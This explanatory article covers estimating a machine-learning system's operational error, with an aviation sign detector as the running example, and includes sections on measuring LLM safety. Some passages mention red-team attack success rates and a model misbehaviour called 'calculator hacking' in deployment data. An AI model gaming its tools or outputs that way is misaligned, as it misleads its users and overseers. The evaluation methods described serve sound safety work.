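# Predicting the operational error of a machine-learning system from its in-sample error and generalisation gap

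## In-sample error, out-of-sample error and the gap between them

The operational error of a machine-learning system is its average error on the inputs it meets in real use. Engineers can't measure it before the system enters service, so they predict it by taking the error measured during development and adding an allowance for the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a model does on new inputs than on the ones it was trained on. These ideas come from statistics and statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how well a rule learned from a finite sample works outside that sample. Aviation regulators in Europe and the United States have worked with industry on using them to approve aircraft equipment, and that work has produced some of the most explicit practical writing on the subject.

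### The sign detector

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) studies a system that warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a "No Entry" sign, which marks an area the aircraft must keep out of. A forward-facing camera on the aircraft supplies video, software turns the video into a sequence of images, and a deep neural network classifies each image as "sign" or "no sign". If enough of twelve successive classifications are detections, further software confirms the sign, which sets off an alert in the cockpit. The pilots still watch for the signs themselves, and the alert is there in case they are distracted. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes a similar detector.

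Suppose the network misses the sign in 0.4% of the images its developers trained it on. The airline that buys the system cares about the images its aircraft will record next year, which don't exist yet. Estimating the error rate on those images from the developers' figure requires a few definitions.

The model is a function f that takes an input x (an image) and returns an output. Training adjusts the function's parameters until the outputs agree as far as possible with known correct answers, and the developers then freeze them. Pai points out that a frozen model is deterministic, so if it gets an image wrong once, it will get that image wrong every time. The randomness in its failures therefore comes from the images it receives, whereas a relay that sometimes sticks can itself behave randomly. Some kinds of image appear much more often than others, and the input distribution P gives the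 long-run share of each possible image. Pai defines the model's probability of failure as the share of wrong answers in an endless run of inputs drawn at random from P. Other authors call the same quantity the "true error" or the "probability of misclassification per random input".

The error metric m is the rule that scores each output, so an error figure can be interpreted only if its metric is known. For the sign detector, we consider only images that contain a sign, and m is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. False alarms would need a separate metric. If the output is a number, such as an angle or a distance, the metric might be the squared difference between the model's value and the true value.

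Developers also divide their data. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the usual routine in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, a report on a camera-based landing aid that the Swiss company Daedalean studied with the US Federal Aviation Administration. Developers fit the parameters on a training set. They then compare candidate models on a validation set, changing the settings and retraining as often as needed. Finally, they evaluate the chosen model on a test set not used in the earlier steps. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that the validation set can become a second training set if developers return to it too freely, which is why a separate test set is needed.

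### Two averages

The in-sample error E_in is the mean of the error metric over a sample of n inputs x_1, …, x_n with correct answers y_1, …, y_n:

E_in = (1/n) × [ m(f(x_1), y_1) + … + m(f(x_n), y_n) ]

By default the sample is the training set. The out-of-sample error E_out is the expected value of the same metric on a new input from the same distribution. If there are finitely many possible inputs, it is a weighted sum over all of them:

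E_out = sum over every possible x of P(x) × m(f(x), y)

For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Anyone with the data can compute E_in. E_out is a fixed number for a given model, but nobody can compute it for a real camera because P is unknown for airport images. *Generalization*, a section of the online book *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes E_out as the error one would observe on an infinite stream of further examples.

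The assumption that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) connects in-sample error to out-of-sample error. "Identically distributed" means that every data point comes from the same unchanging distribution. "Independent" means that drawing one point tells you nothing about the next. Video frames easily violate independence, because two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly the same picture, and whatever hid the sign in one probably hides it in the other. Ten thousand frames from fifty taxi runs are therefore much less informative than ten thousand frames from ten thousand runs. The data are not identically distributed if the developers collected everything in July and the aircraft flies all year.

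Under i.i.d. sampling, the mean error of an already fixed model on a fresh sample is an unbiased estimate of E_out, so estimating E_out is the ordinary statistical problem of estimating a mean. The training error is a biased estimate, usually lower than E_out, because training chose the model's parameters to do well on those same images.

### The gap

The generalisation gap is E_out minus E_in, which gives the identity at the centre of the whole method:

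E_out = E_in + (E_out − E_in)

The equation E_out = E_in + (E_out − E_in) holds whatever number is used for E_in. A developer can use it to predict E_out only if they can state the gap, E_out − E_in, or an upper bound on it, without already knowing E_out. If they can show that the gap is at most some tolerance ε, then E_out is at most E_in + ε, which is a usable figure.

An invented example shows the pieces. Let the images that contain a sign fall into three conditions, and let an all-knowing observer record how often the trained network misses the sign in each:

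| Condition | Share of all images | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 0.5% |
| Dusk | 15% | 2% |
| Rain | 5% | 10% |

The out-of-sample error is 0.80 × 0.5% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.4% + 0.3% + 0.5% = 1.2%. The developers trained the network on 10,000 images drawn from the same mix, and it misses the sign in 40 of them, so E_in is 0.4% and the gap is 0.8 percentage points. On 10,000 fresh images, it would miss about 120 signs, roughly 80 more than on the training images. The developers cannot work out this difference from the training count alone.

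A program that stores all 10,000 training images with their answers and replies "no sign" to anything else has a training error of zero. Its out-of-sample error is close to 100%, because almost every new image differs from the stored ones by at least a few pixels, so the gap accounts for all of the out-of-sample error. Deep neural networks are big enough to memorise in roughly this way, yet in practice they often do well on new data. *Generalization* concludes that, for such models, a low training error is not enough to certify a low error on new inputs, but it does not imply a high one either.

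A small gap does not by itself show that a system is good. A crude detector that misses 30% of signs in training and 30% in operation has a gap of zero and is useless. The gap measures how far E_in can be trusted as an estimate of out-of-sample error, so one still has to check E_in itself.

Definitions of the generalisation gap differ in sign. Kawaguchi et al., in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, subtract the training error from the expected error, so a model that does worse on new data has a positive gap. *Generalization* subtracts the expected error from the training error. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the absolute difference in its Concept Paper Issue 2 of 2024, which sets out the evidence it expects from applicants for machine learning in aviation, including quantified generalisation bounds. A bound on the absolute gap limits E_out from both below and above.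 The upper limit is the one that matters for safety, because a detector that does better than its training error is not a concern.

### How the terms reached aviation

The mathematics goes back to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published "On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to their Probabilities" in 1971. Mathematicians already knew that the observed frequency of a single event, fixed in advance, approaches its probability as the sample grows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis worked out when this happens for a whole class of events at once. Machine learning needs this broader result because training uses the data to select a model, so a guarantee has to cover every model that might have been selected. EASA credits the paper with relating a learning algorithm's ability to generalise to the complexity of the set of models it selects from.

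Aviation had little use for these error measures while people wrote its software by hand. Pai notes that the prevailing assurance guidelines for aircraft software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process to find and correct mistakes. This approach suits neural networks badly because, as Balduzzi and colleagues observe, they usually have millions of parameters, which nobody can inspect and understand one by one as they would lines of code. If people cannot tell whether a program is correct by reading it, they must rely more on its measured performance and explain why performance on the developers' data should carry over to data nobody has checked.

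EASA and Daedalean studied this in a ten-month project that ended in March 2020 with the report *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (CoDANN). Announcing the report's publication, EASA called it a first major step in defining "learning assurance", the agency's name for the machine-learning counterpart of its software assurance rules. The follow-up project's report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), lists the study of generalisation among the main outcomes of the first project. It also corrects wording in the first report that could suggest the test set is used in the cycle of training and re-training, and states that it must not be. EASA drew on both projects for the guidance it opened to consultation in April 2021, the forerunner of its 2024 guidance paper.

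Balduzzi and colleagues restate the CoDANN argument, defining E_in as a mean and E_out as an expectation. They stress that every result of the theory refers to a probability space of inputs, so E_in is meaningful only if the developers identify that space precisely and the data represent it. They note that identifying the space is difficult for images. Developers can start by listing conditions such as weather, time of day and the aircraft's position, but an explicit list may omit things that are hard to name.

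### What "in-sample" can mean

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project on these questions, acknowledges that terminology varies between documents. "In-sample error", for example, has at least three meanings.

In-sample error means the training error in much of learning theory. In engineering documents it can mean any error that the developers computed before release, including errors on validation or test data. EASA's Concept Paper uses both meanings on a single page. It introduces in-sample errors as "the errors computed during the development phase", and a few lines later the key to its formula for the gap defines E_in as the "training error of the model". Balduzzi and colleagues define E_in on the training set, but when they derive numerical guarantees they apply the same symbol to a test set, and they call the errors they observed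 on the validation set "in-sample errors".

The distinction matters because the different errors need different allowances. Suppose the sign detector's developers also have 2,000 fresh, independently drawn images, on which the network misses 22 signs, an error of 1.1%. This figure differs from E_out only through sampling variation, and an allowance of half a percentage point covers most of that. The sum is 1.6%, which is above the true 1.2%. If a colleague reads "in-sample error" as training error and adds the same half point to 0.4%, the result is 0.9%, which is below the true error. The allowance was right for an error on fresh data, but it doesn't cover the amount by which training lowered the error on the training images.

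Statisticians have a meaning of their own, which follows from Bradley Efron's 1986 paper on the bias of the apparent error rate and appears in chapter 7 of *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman. Keep the training inputs exactly as they are, but draw a new outcome at each of them. The in-sample error is then the expected error of the trained model on these new outcomes. It normally exceeds the training error, and the difference is called the optimism of the training error. For squared error its expected value has a neat form:

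expected optimism = (2/n) × [ Cov(ŷ_1, y_1) + … + Cov(ŷ_n, y_n) ]

Here ŷ_i is the model's prediction at the i-th training input, y_i is the outcome observed there, and Cov is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together across repetitions of the whole experiment. The more each observation pulls its own prediction towards itself, the more the training error understates the model's error.

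The effect appears even in a model that predicts every outcome with the average of ten noisy measurements of one quantity, with a noise variance of 1. Each measurement contributes a tenth of the average, so its covariance with the prediction is 0.1, and the expected optimism is 0.2. The expected mean squared distance from that average is 0.9 for the original ten measurements and 1.1 for ten new ones, which confirms the difference of 0.2. For a linear regression with d fitted coefficients, n observations and noise variance σ², the expected optimism is 2dσ²/n, which grows with the number of coefficients and shrinks with the amount of data.

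Efron's definition of optimism is of little use for the sign detector because it concerns new outcomes at the training inputs. Whether a given image contains a sign does not change, so the new outcomes would match the old ones apart from occasional labelling mistakes. Optimism in this sense is therefore close to zero, even for the program that memorised its training images, because that program makes its errors on new images. Corrections for this optimism, such as Mallows's C_p for linear regression, estimate something other than E_out, and adding such a correction to an image classifier's training error would miss most of the gap.

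### The error in use

EASA's label for E_out raises a larger problem than the ones around E_in. The Concept Paper calls E_out the "expected operational error" and describes out-of-sample errors as those computed during the operation of the system. But the formulas contain only one input distribution, and both the training data and the guarantee are based on it. The label is accurate if inputs in real use come from that same distribution, but the definition of E_out does not ensure that they do.

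Balduzzi and colleagues show how hard it is to collect data that cover a system's operating conditions. They compared their images with the conditions in which the landing aid was supposed to work. Most of the images came from ordinary, well-aligned approaches, which they welcomed because the system would mostly meet such approaches in service. But they had too few images with poor weather or desert backgrounds, and none of runways wider than 50 metres. Steep approaches far off the centreline were also rare, because they are dangerous to fly. The team concluded that the data were not complete enough, as they had expected from a collection effort of moderate size.

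The error in real use therefore needs a symbol of its own. E_op is the expected value of the error metric on the inputs that the system meets in operation, whatever their distribution. The domain gap is E_op minus E_out, and the full account of the error has three terms:

E_op = E_in + (E_out − E_in) + (E_op − E_out)

Suppose the airline flies next year to wetter and darker airports, so that 60% of the images are taken in clear daylight, 20% at dusk and 20% in rain. The same network still misses 0.5%, 2% and 10% of the signs in the three conditions. The operational error is now 0.3% + 0.4% + 2.0%, or 2.7%. The in-sample error accounts for 0.4 percentage points of this, the generalisation gap for 0.8 and the domain gap for 1.5. In an unusually dry year the domain gap could be negative. More images from the original mix would help the developers estimate the 1.2% error on that mix more precisely,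 but no number of them would help predict how often it will rain at the new airports.

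## When an in-sample error means something

Anyone can average the errors in a file of data. The sign detector's developers can compute their 0.4% without knowing which airports the images came from or who labelled them. The figure estimates something beyond the file only under six conditions:

1. There is a stated population of inputs that the error is supposed to describe.
2. The data are a sample from that population.
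3. The data points are independent, or the analysis allows for their dependence.
4. The "correct answers" in the file are correct.
5. The metric counts the failure that matters.
6. The system under test is the system that goes into service.

These requirements apply to both training data and held-out data. Held-out data must also have played no part in building the model. Developers break this requirement when they reuse a test set or train on leaked benchmark questions.

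### A stated population

For a physical system, the population comes from the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which the system should work. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD by its parameters, their allowed ranges and, "when relevant", how often the values occur. The parameters cover the environment (rain, brightness), the aircraft's state (altitude, pitch) and the health of its equipment.

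The frequencies always matter for an average error. An ODD that permits clear daylight, dusk and rain is compatible with both mixes of images in the sign-detector example, which have errors of 1.2% and 2.7%. It is also compatible with any error from 0.5%, if every image shows clear daylight, to 10%, if every image shows rain. A pilot can decide when to use the detector from the limits alone, but they don't define an E_out. Ranges can also include combinations that never happen. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, an ODD for take-off covers speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 and altitudes up to 15,000 feet, but Mach 0 at 15,000 feet never occurs because no airport is that high.

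A missing parameter is harder to spot than a missing frequency. Suppose the take-off ODD lists only altitude and Mach number, and the aircraft flies in warmer air than the developers' data came from. The model receives a reading within the ODD's limits but gives a response suited to a different speed. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data. They warn that in-flight monitoring may miss them, since anyone who knew how to detect them would have put the parameter in the ODD. Testing, a review of the ODD or service records can reveal the problem. One sign is an error rate that differs between airports or months by more than chance would explain, even though the listed parameters are the same.

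The remedy is to rewrite the ODD and, usually, to collect more data. If heavy cargo aircraft turn out to exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, the developers can exclude cargo aircraft or extend the speed range. They can also shrink the ODD to fit the data they have. In the same example, they have too little take-off data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above.

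Language models have no defined operating range like an aircraft's flight envelope, and most tests of them begin with a list of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population". This makes it possible to calculate error bars, but they describe performance on questions like those in the test. Applying them to what users ask requires a separate argument. For tests in which people attack a model, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls for something closer to an operational design domain (ODD). Its "probabilistic threat model" specifies what counts as a successful attack, how the attackers' goals are distributed and what resources the attackers have.

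### A sample from that population

Developers often collect whatever data is easy to collect, as Balduzzi and colleagues did with their mostly ordinary, well-aligned approaches. The obvious check is to compare how often each ODD condition occurs in the data set with how often it should occur in service, which works for conditions that somebody has recorded. A research project for EASA tried a range of methods for assessing whether data sets are complete and representative, and identified more than fifteen factors that affect the assessment. None of the methods could isolate even some of those factors, and all needed expert analysis to interpret.

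Developers can deliberately test on a mix of conditions that differs from the population's, as long as they know the population's proportions. Suppose they test the sign detector on 1,000 images from each of the three conditions, to include enough images of rain. The raw average error is about 4.2%, which is not the error rate at any airport. Weighting the three error rates by 80%, 15% and 5% recovers the 1.2%.

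No such weights exist for a set of cases chosen because they were hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's language models, reports error rates on conversations for which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and warns that these rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Comparisons between models on such a set also need care. In another of the card's tests, attacking models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to do worse.

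Results from other OpenAI researchers show how much the choice of sample matters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They then predicted whether each type of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. In the 13 cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and a comparison was possible, they got the direction right 12 times. Predictions from deliberately hard prompts were right 7 times, which is about chance. Over all 20 types of misbehaviour, however, predictions from the uniform sample scored no better on average than a forecast of no change. The sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe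 only the remaining traffic.

A perfect score on a hard test set is no safer a basis for estimating the error rate in use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that zero harmful outputs on a test set put no upper limit on harm in use without some assumption linking the test inputs to those in use, because the failures could all come from kinds of input that are rare in the test and common in use. Kaur also compared the wording of two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure, the average similarity was 0.18 between prompts within the test sets and 0.057 between the test sets and the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets may still resemble what real attackers write.

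Some curated sets aren't even hard in the way intended. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 "harmful" prompts from a published study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten prompts supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity, but the researchers judged that a helpful answer would clearly break the rules for only one of them.

A red-team exercise (a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave) can show that a failure exists. One reproducible harmful answer is enough, however the test cases were sampled. A fixed set of hard cases also helps developers check that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. Neither use gives an E_in that can be added to a generalisation gap.

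### Independence and the effective sample size

Because video frames from one drive resemble each other, the number of frames overstates the evidence. To work out by how much, suppose a file holds n points in clusters of m, such as m frames from each drive. The error metric has variance σ², and any two points in the same cluster have correlation ρ. In the sum over one cluster, each of the m points contributes σ² to the variance and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Adding up the clusters and dividing by n² gives

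variance of the mean error = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. Independent points would give the same variance with a smaller sample, the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose the developers drive a camera car around airports 100 times and keep 1,000 frames from each drive, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9, so the 100,000 frames carry about as much information as 990 independent ones. If the network misses 1.2% of the signs, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, but an analyst who ignored the clusters would report 0.07. Longer recordings barely help, because the effective size would already be 917 with only 100 frames per drive and can't exceed 1,000, the number of drives divided by ρ. Another 100 drives would double the effective size.

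The correlation shows in how much the error rate varies from drive to drive. With independent frames, nearly all drives would have a miss rate between 0.5% and 1.9%. With ρ = 0.1 the spread is ten times as large, so many drives would have no misses and a few would have a great many. (The same correlation matters when a system has to detect a sign at least once in a whole encounter, which is a question about failure rates per encounter.)

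Miller brought the standard correction to tests of language models. Clustered standard errors need no separate estimate of ρ, because they use the observed scores directly:

SE_clustered² = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole cluster, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points where the ordinary formula gave 0.44. The test was therefore about as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the correction raised the standard error only from 0.46 to 0.51, so you can't tell how serious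 the problem is from the number of clusters alone.

Benchmarks that generate many questions from one template can be much worse. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 between them. It estimates its effective sample size at about 130 and widens its margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points. Even a small correlation can matter if the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined differences between pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, which has about 859 questions per subject. The median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair a correlation of 0.036 produced a design effect of 31.5.

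The correction fails if there are too few clusters. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems and scored a small language model on them. The score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, raised this coverage to 85%. In a similar exercise with programming tasks from a single software project, the resampled intervals never contained the true score, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu got coverage close to 95% in both exercises by estimating ρ from other results and using it to widen the intervals.

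*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that error bars based on the central limit theorem, including Miller's, are unreliable below a few hundred data points, and recommends Bayesian intervals or better-suited classical ones. For adaptive tests, Kaur counts a hundred attacks by one expert as a single trial if each attack is based on the response to the last. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over.

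### Correct answers

A perfect model has a measured error of 3% on a test set with 3% wrong labels, and such test sets are common. In "Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) examined tests in which language models write code for chip designs, and found that between 5% and 10% of the tasks were ambiguous and that many of the tasks models consistently failed were flawed.

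As a model improves, wrong labels account for a larger share of its measured errors. Rechecking every apparent failure is therefore worthwhile, but it can only lower the error estimate. A wrong label can also make a real failure look like a success, so somebody has to check a random sample of the apparent successes as well.

For open-ended answers there is often no label, and a second AI model grades the output. Let α be the true failure rate. The grader flags a share TPR of the real failures (its true-positive rate) and a share FPR of the acceptable outputs (its false-positive rate). Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected share of flagged outputs as

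flagged = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs gives these results:

| True failure rate | Share of outputs flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% |
| 1% | 1.89% |
| 10% | 9.90% |

The grader's estimate is nearly right when the true rate is 10%, but when the true rate is 0.1%, more than nine in ten of its flags are false alarms. Solving the equation for α gives (flagged − FPR)/(TPR − FPR), but any uncertainty about the grader carries over to the answer. If the developers know only that the false-positive rate is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the estimate of α is uncertain by about 0.2 percentage points either way, and they cannot tell a failure rate of 0.1% from zero. Even narrowing the false-positive rate to that range would require people to check about 9,500 acceptable outputs.

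It is usually cheaper to have people review everything the grader flags. Out of 100,000 outputs with 100 real failures, this grader would flag about 1,090, and reviewers would confirm 90 of them as failures. The other ten failures would be among the nearly 99,000 unflagged outputs, where a random check of a thousand would probably find none. To estimate what share the grader misses, developers can give it outputs they already know to be failures, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones it misses in practice.

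Running the same grader repeatedly does little to help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had AI models grade each answer ten times and found the gradings so strongly correlated that ten gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More test questions don't help either if a grader systematically favours one system over another. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates this bias from the rest of the error and concludes that only additional graders reduce it. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and a grader is 80% accurate on both. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, one appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Developers should therefore measure a grader's error rates on outputs from the system they are testing.

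Sometimes the disagreement is over the review standard rather than any single verdict. *One note in three* (2026) reviewed notes written by AI scribes, which draft medical records from consultations. The share of notes flagged for an error rose from 28% to 97% when only the standard changed. Neither figure means much unless the standard behind it is published too.

### A metric that counts the failure that matters

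Training minimises a loss, a smooth function that an algorithm can reduce step by step. A miss rate isn't smooth, so developers train on a substitute. For a classifier, the substitute is commonly the cross-entropy. For an image containing a sign, this equals −ln p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to "sign". The average loss differs from the miss rate, but developers may be tempted to use it as the in-sample error because it is already in the training log.

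A network can have a lower average loss than another and still miss more signs. Suppose two networks are each tested on 100 images with a sign, and each reports a sign if p is above 0.5. Network A assigns 0.6 to every image, so it misses nothing, and its average loss is 0.51. Network B assigns 0.99 to 98 of the images and 0.4 to the other two, so it misses 2% of the signs, but its average loss is only 0.03. The loss does limit the miss rate, because each miss has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so the miss rate can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. That limit is about 4% for B, twice its true miss rate, and 74% for A, which misses none. The developers have the network's outputs, so they should count the misses directly.

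A failure rate depends on what counts as one opportunity to fail. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that compared two ways of getting a model to answer harmful requests, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the study generated 392 responses to each request and selected the one that looked most harmful. For the second, it generated one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so much of the difference could come from the number of responses generated.

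Kaur found a similar difficulty in Anthropic's document on its Claude 2 model. The document reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. But the testers drew five responses to each prompt, and the document doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't use the published figures to calculate the rate of bad responses, which is the rate that would matter to users. Testers can avoid this by writing down the metric, including the unit it counts, before the test and keeping the individual results so that others can count differently.

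### The same system in test and in use

The network that runs on an aircraft is seldom identical to the one that developers trained. To fit it onto certified hardware, engineers convert it to another format and often quantise it, storing its parameters with fewer digits. An image that scored 0.503 before conversion might score 0.498 afterwards, turning a detection into a miss. Cima and colleagues make it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one. Their development process has separate steps for implementing the trained model on its target platform and for verifying it there. They note that the development platform affects more than how code is written and compiled, because in machine learning the data and the training software also shape the function.

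The simplest solution is to repeat the test on the final hardware. If that is too slow for the whole test set, the developers can run the original and converted versions on the same inputs and count how often their answers differ. If the two versions disagree on at most 0.1% of inputs, their error rates can't differ by more than 0.1 percentage points. For example, if the original version's miss rate is 1.2%, the converted version's is between 1.1% and 1.3%. This comparison needs no labels, so the developers can use far more images than they could label.

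With a language model, the system includes more than the network. An operator adds a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), connects tools such as web search and may add filters that block some outputs. Any of these can change the failure rate. OpenAI ran its tests on difficult conversations without its system-level safeguards, to check the model's own behaviour. The results therefore describe the model alone, while people use it with the safeguards in place. Nineteen days after publication, OpenAI corrected some of the model's scores on a set of health questions because the original test had been misconfigured. In an older case, the blogger thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had released one version of its o1 model and published test results for another.

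Differences between the test and production environments can matter more than any other source of error. Williams and colleagues made their largest error for GPT-5.4 on a misbehaviour they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, they reran GPT-5.4 in the test environment on conversations it had already had with real users. The model and inputs now matched, so any remaining difference had to come from the environment, for instance from tools that behaved differently in the simulation. Such differences accounted for most of their largest errors. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, their worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

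## Estimating the error from held-out data

A held-out test makes E_out easy to estimate because the developers freeze the model before they draw the test images. Testing the model on n images drawn independently at random is then like flipping a coin n times, with probability E_out of a "miss" on each flip, regardless of the network's size.

### Hoeffding's inequality

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a limit on how far an average of this kind is likely to stray from its expected value. For a fixed model, n independent test inputs and an error metric that lies between 0 and 1,

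P(|E_out − held-out error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To prove the bound, let D be the amount by which one input's score exceeds E_out. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of exp(sD) is at most exp(s²/8) for any positive number s. The inputs are independent, so we can multiply these limits, and the expected value of exp(s × the sum of all n D's) is at most exp(ns²/8). If the held-out error exceeds E_out by ε or more, that sum is at least nε and the exponential is at least exp(snε). The probability that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its expected value divided by that level, so the probability of this is at most exp(ns²/8 − snε). Setting s = 4ε minimises this limit, giving exp(−2nε²). The same limit applies to a held-out error that is too low by ε or more, and adding the two gives the factor of 2.

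Testers usually begin with a tolerance and want to know how many inputs they need. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of a misleading test that they are willing to accept, and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

| Tolerance ε | Inputs for 95% confidence | Inputs for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 738 | 1,521 |
| 1 percentage point | 18,445 | 38,005 |
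| 0.1 percentage points | 1,844,440 | 3,800,452 |

The number of held-out inputs needed depends more strongly on the tolerance than on the confidence level. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% roughly doubles the number, but making the tolerance ten times as tight multiplies it by a hundred.

### The exact binomial interval

For an error metric that is always 0 or 1, developers can get a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality gives by using the exact binomial interval, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934. Suppose the detector misses 50 signs in 10,000 test images, a held-out error of 0.5%. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a tolerance of 1.36 percentage points, so E_out is at most about 1.9%. The exact binomial interval runs from 0.37% to 0.66%. Its upper limit is the miss rate at which a test would produce 50 or fewer misses only 2.5% of the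 time, and its lower limit is the rate at which 50 or more misses would be equally unlikely.

Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it holds for every possible miss rate, including 50%, where test results vary most. In a test of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the measured miss rate is 0.5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only 0.07 points if it is 0.5%. The exact method accounts for this smaller variation. The two methods differ even more in small tests. In the earlier example, where the network missed 22 signs in 2,000 fresh images, the exact interval is about 0.7% to 1.7%, while Hoeffding's upper limit is 4.1%.

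Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for planning, for partial scores between 0 and 1, and for the comparisons of many models described below. Neither method works for a metric with no maximum, such as the squared error of a distance estimate, unless the developers cap it. If only the upper limit matters, they can assign the whole 5% to that side, which lowers the exact limit in the 10,000-image example from 0.66% to 0.63%.

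### What the confidence level refers to

The 95% describes how reliably the method produces intervals that contain E_out. E_out is fixed, but the interval depends on which test images are drawn. If many teams each drew their own 10,000 images and tested the same frozen detector, at least 95% of their exact intervals would contain E_out. No team could tell from its own results whether its interval was one of the exceptions. The 95% does not measure how often the detector is right or how sure anyone can be about a particular image.

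The calculation assumes that the team chose n in advance. A team that keeps adding images until the upper limit falls below its target will tend to stop when the measured error happens to be low, so its intervals will fail to contain E_out more often than the stated 5%.

### Choosing the best of many models

Developers rarely train just one network. Suppose they train 1,000 and keep the one with the lowest error on a validation set of 10,000 images. Each network has a small chance of a misleading result, and the chance that at least one of them does is no greater than the sum of the separate chances. For k networks, Hoeffding's limit therefore becomes 2k exp(−2nε²), and the tolerance becomes

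ε = √( [ln k + ln(2/δ)] / (2n) )

With k = 1,000 networks, ln k is 6.9 and the tolerance at 95% confidence grows from 1.36 to 2.30 percentage points. Increasing the validation set from 10,000 to about 28,700 images would bring the tolerance back to 1.36 points. With the original 10,000 images, even a million networks would raise it to only 2.96 points.

This formula bounds the effect of selection, but the chosen network's validation error still tends to underestimate its true error. If all 1,000 networks had a true miss rate of 1.2% and made independent errors, they would miss 120 signs on average, but the best would miss only about 86 by chance. The developers would choose that network and record a validation error of 0.86%. In practice, networks trained on the same data tend to miss the same signs, so their validation errors differ less and the bias is smaller.

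A fresh test set removes the bias because the developers choose the model before they use the set. The chosen model is then fixed, so the ordinary interval applies. Many people skip this step. *Generalization* states that the accuracies reported in its book are validation accuracies, because the experiments have no true test sets.

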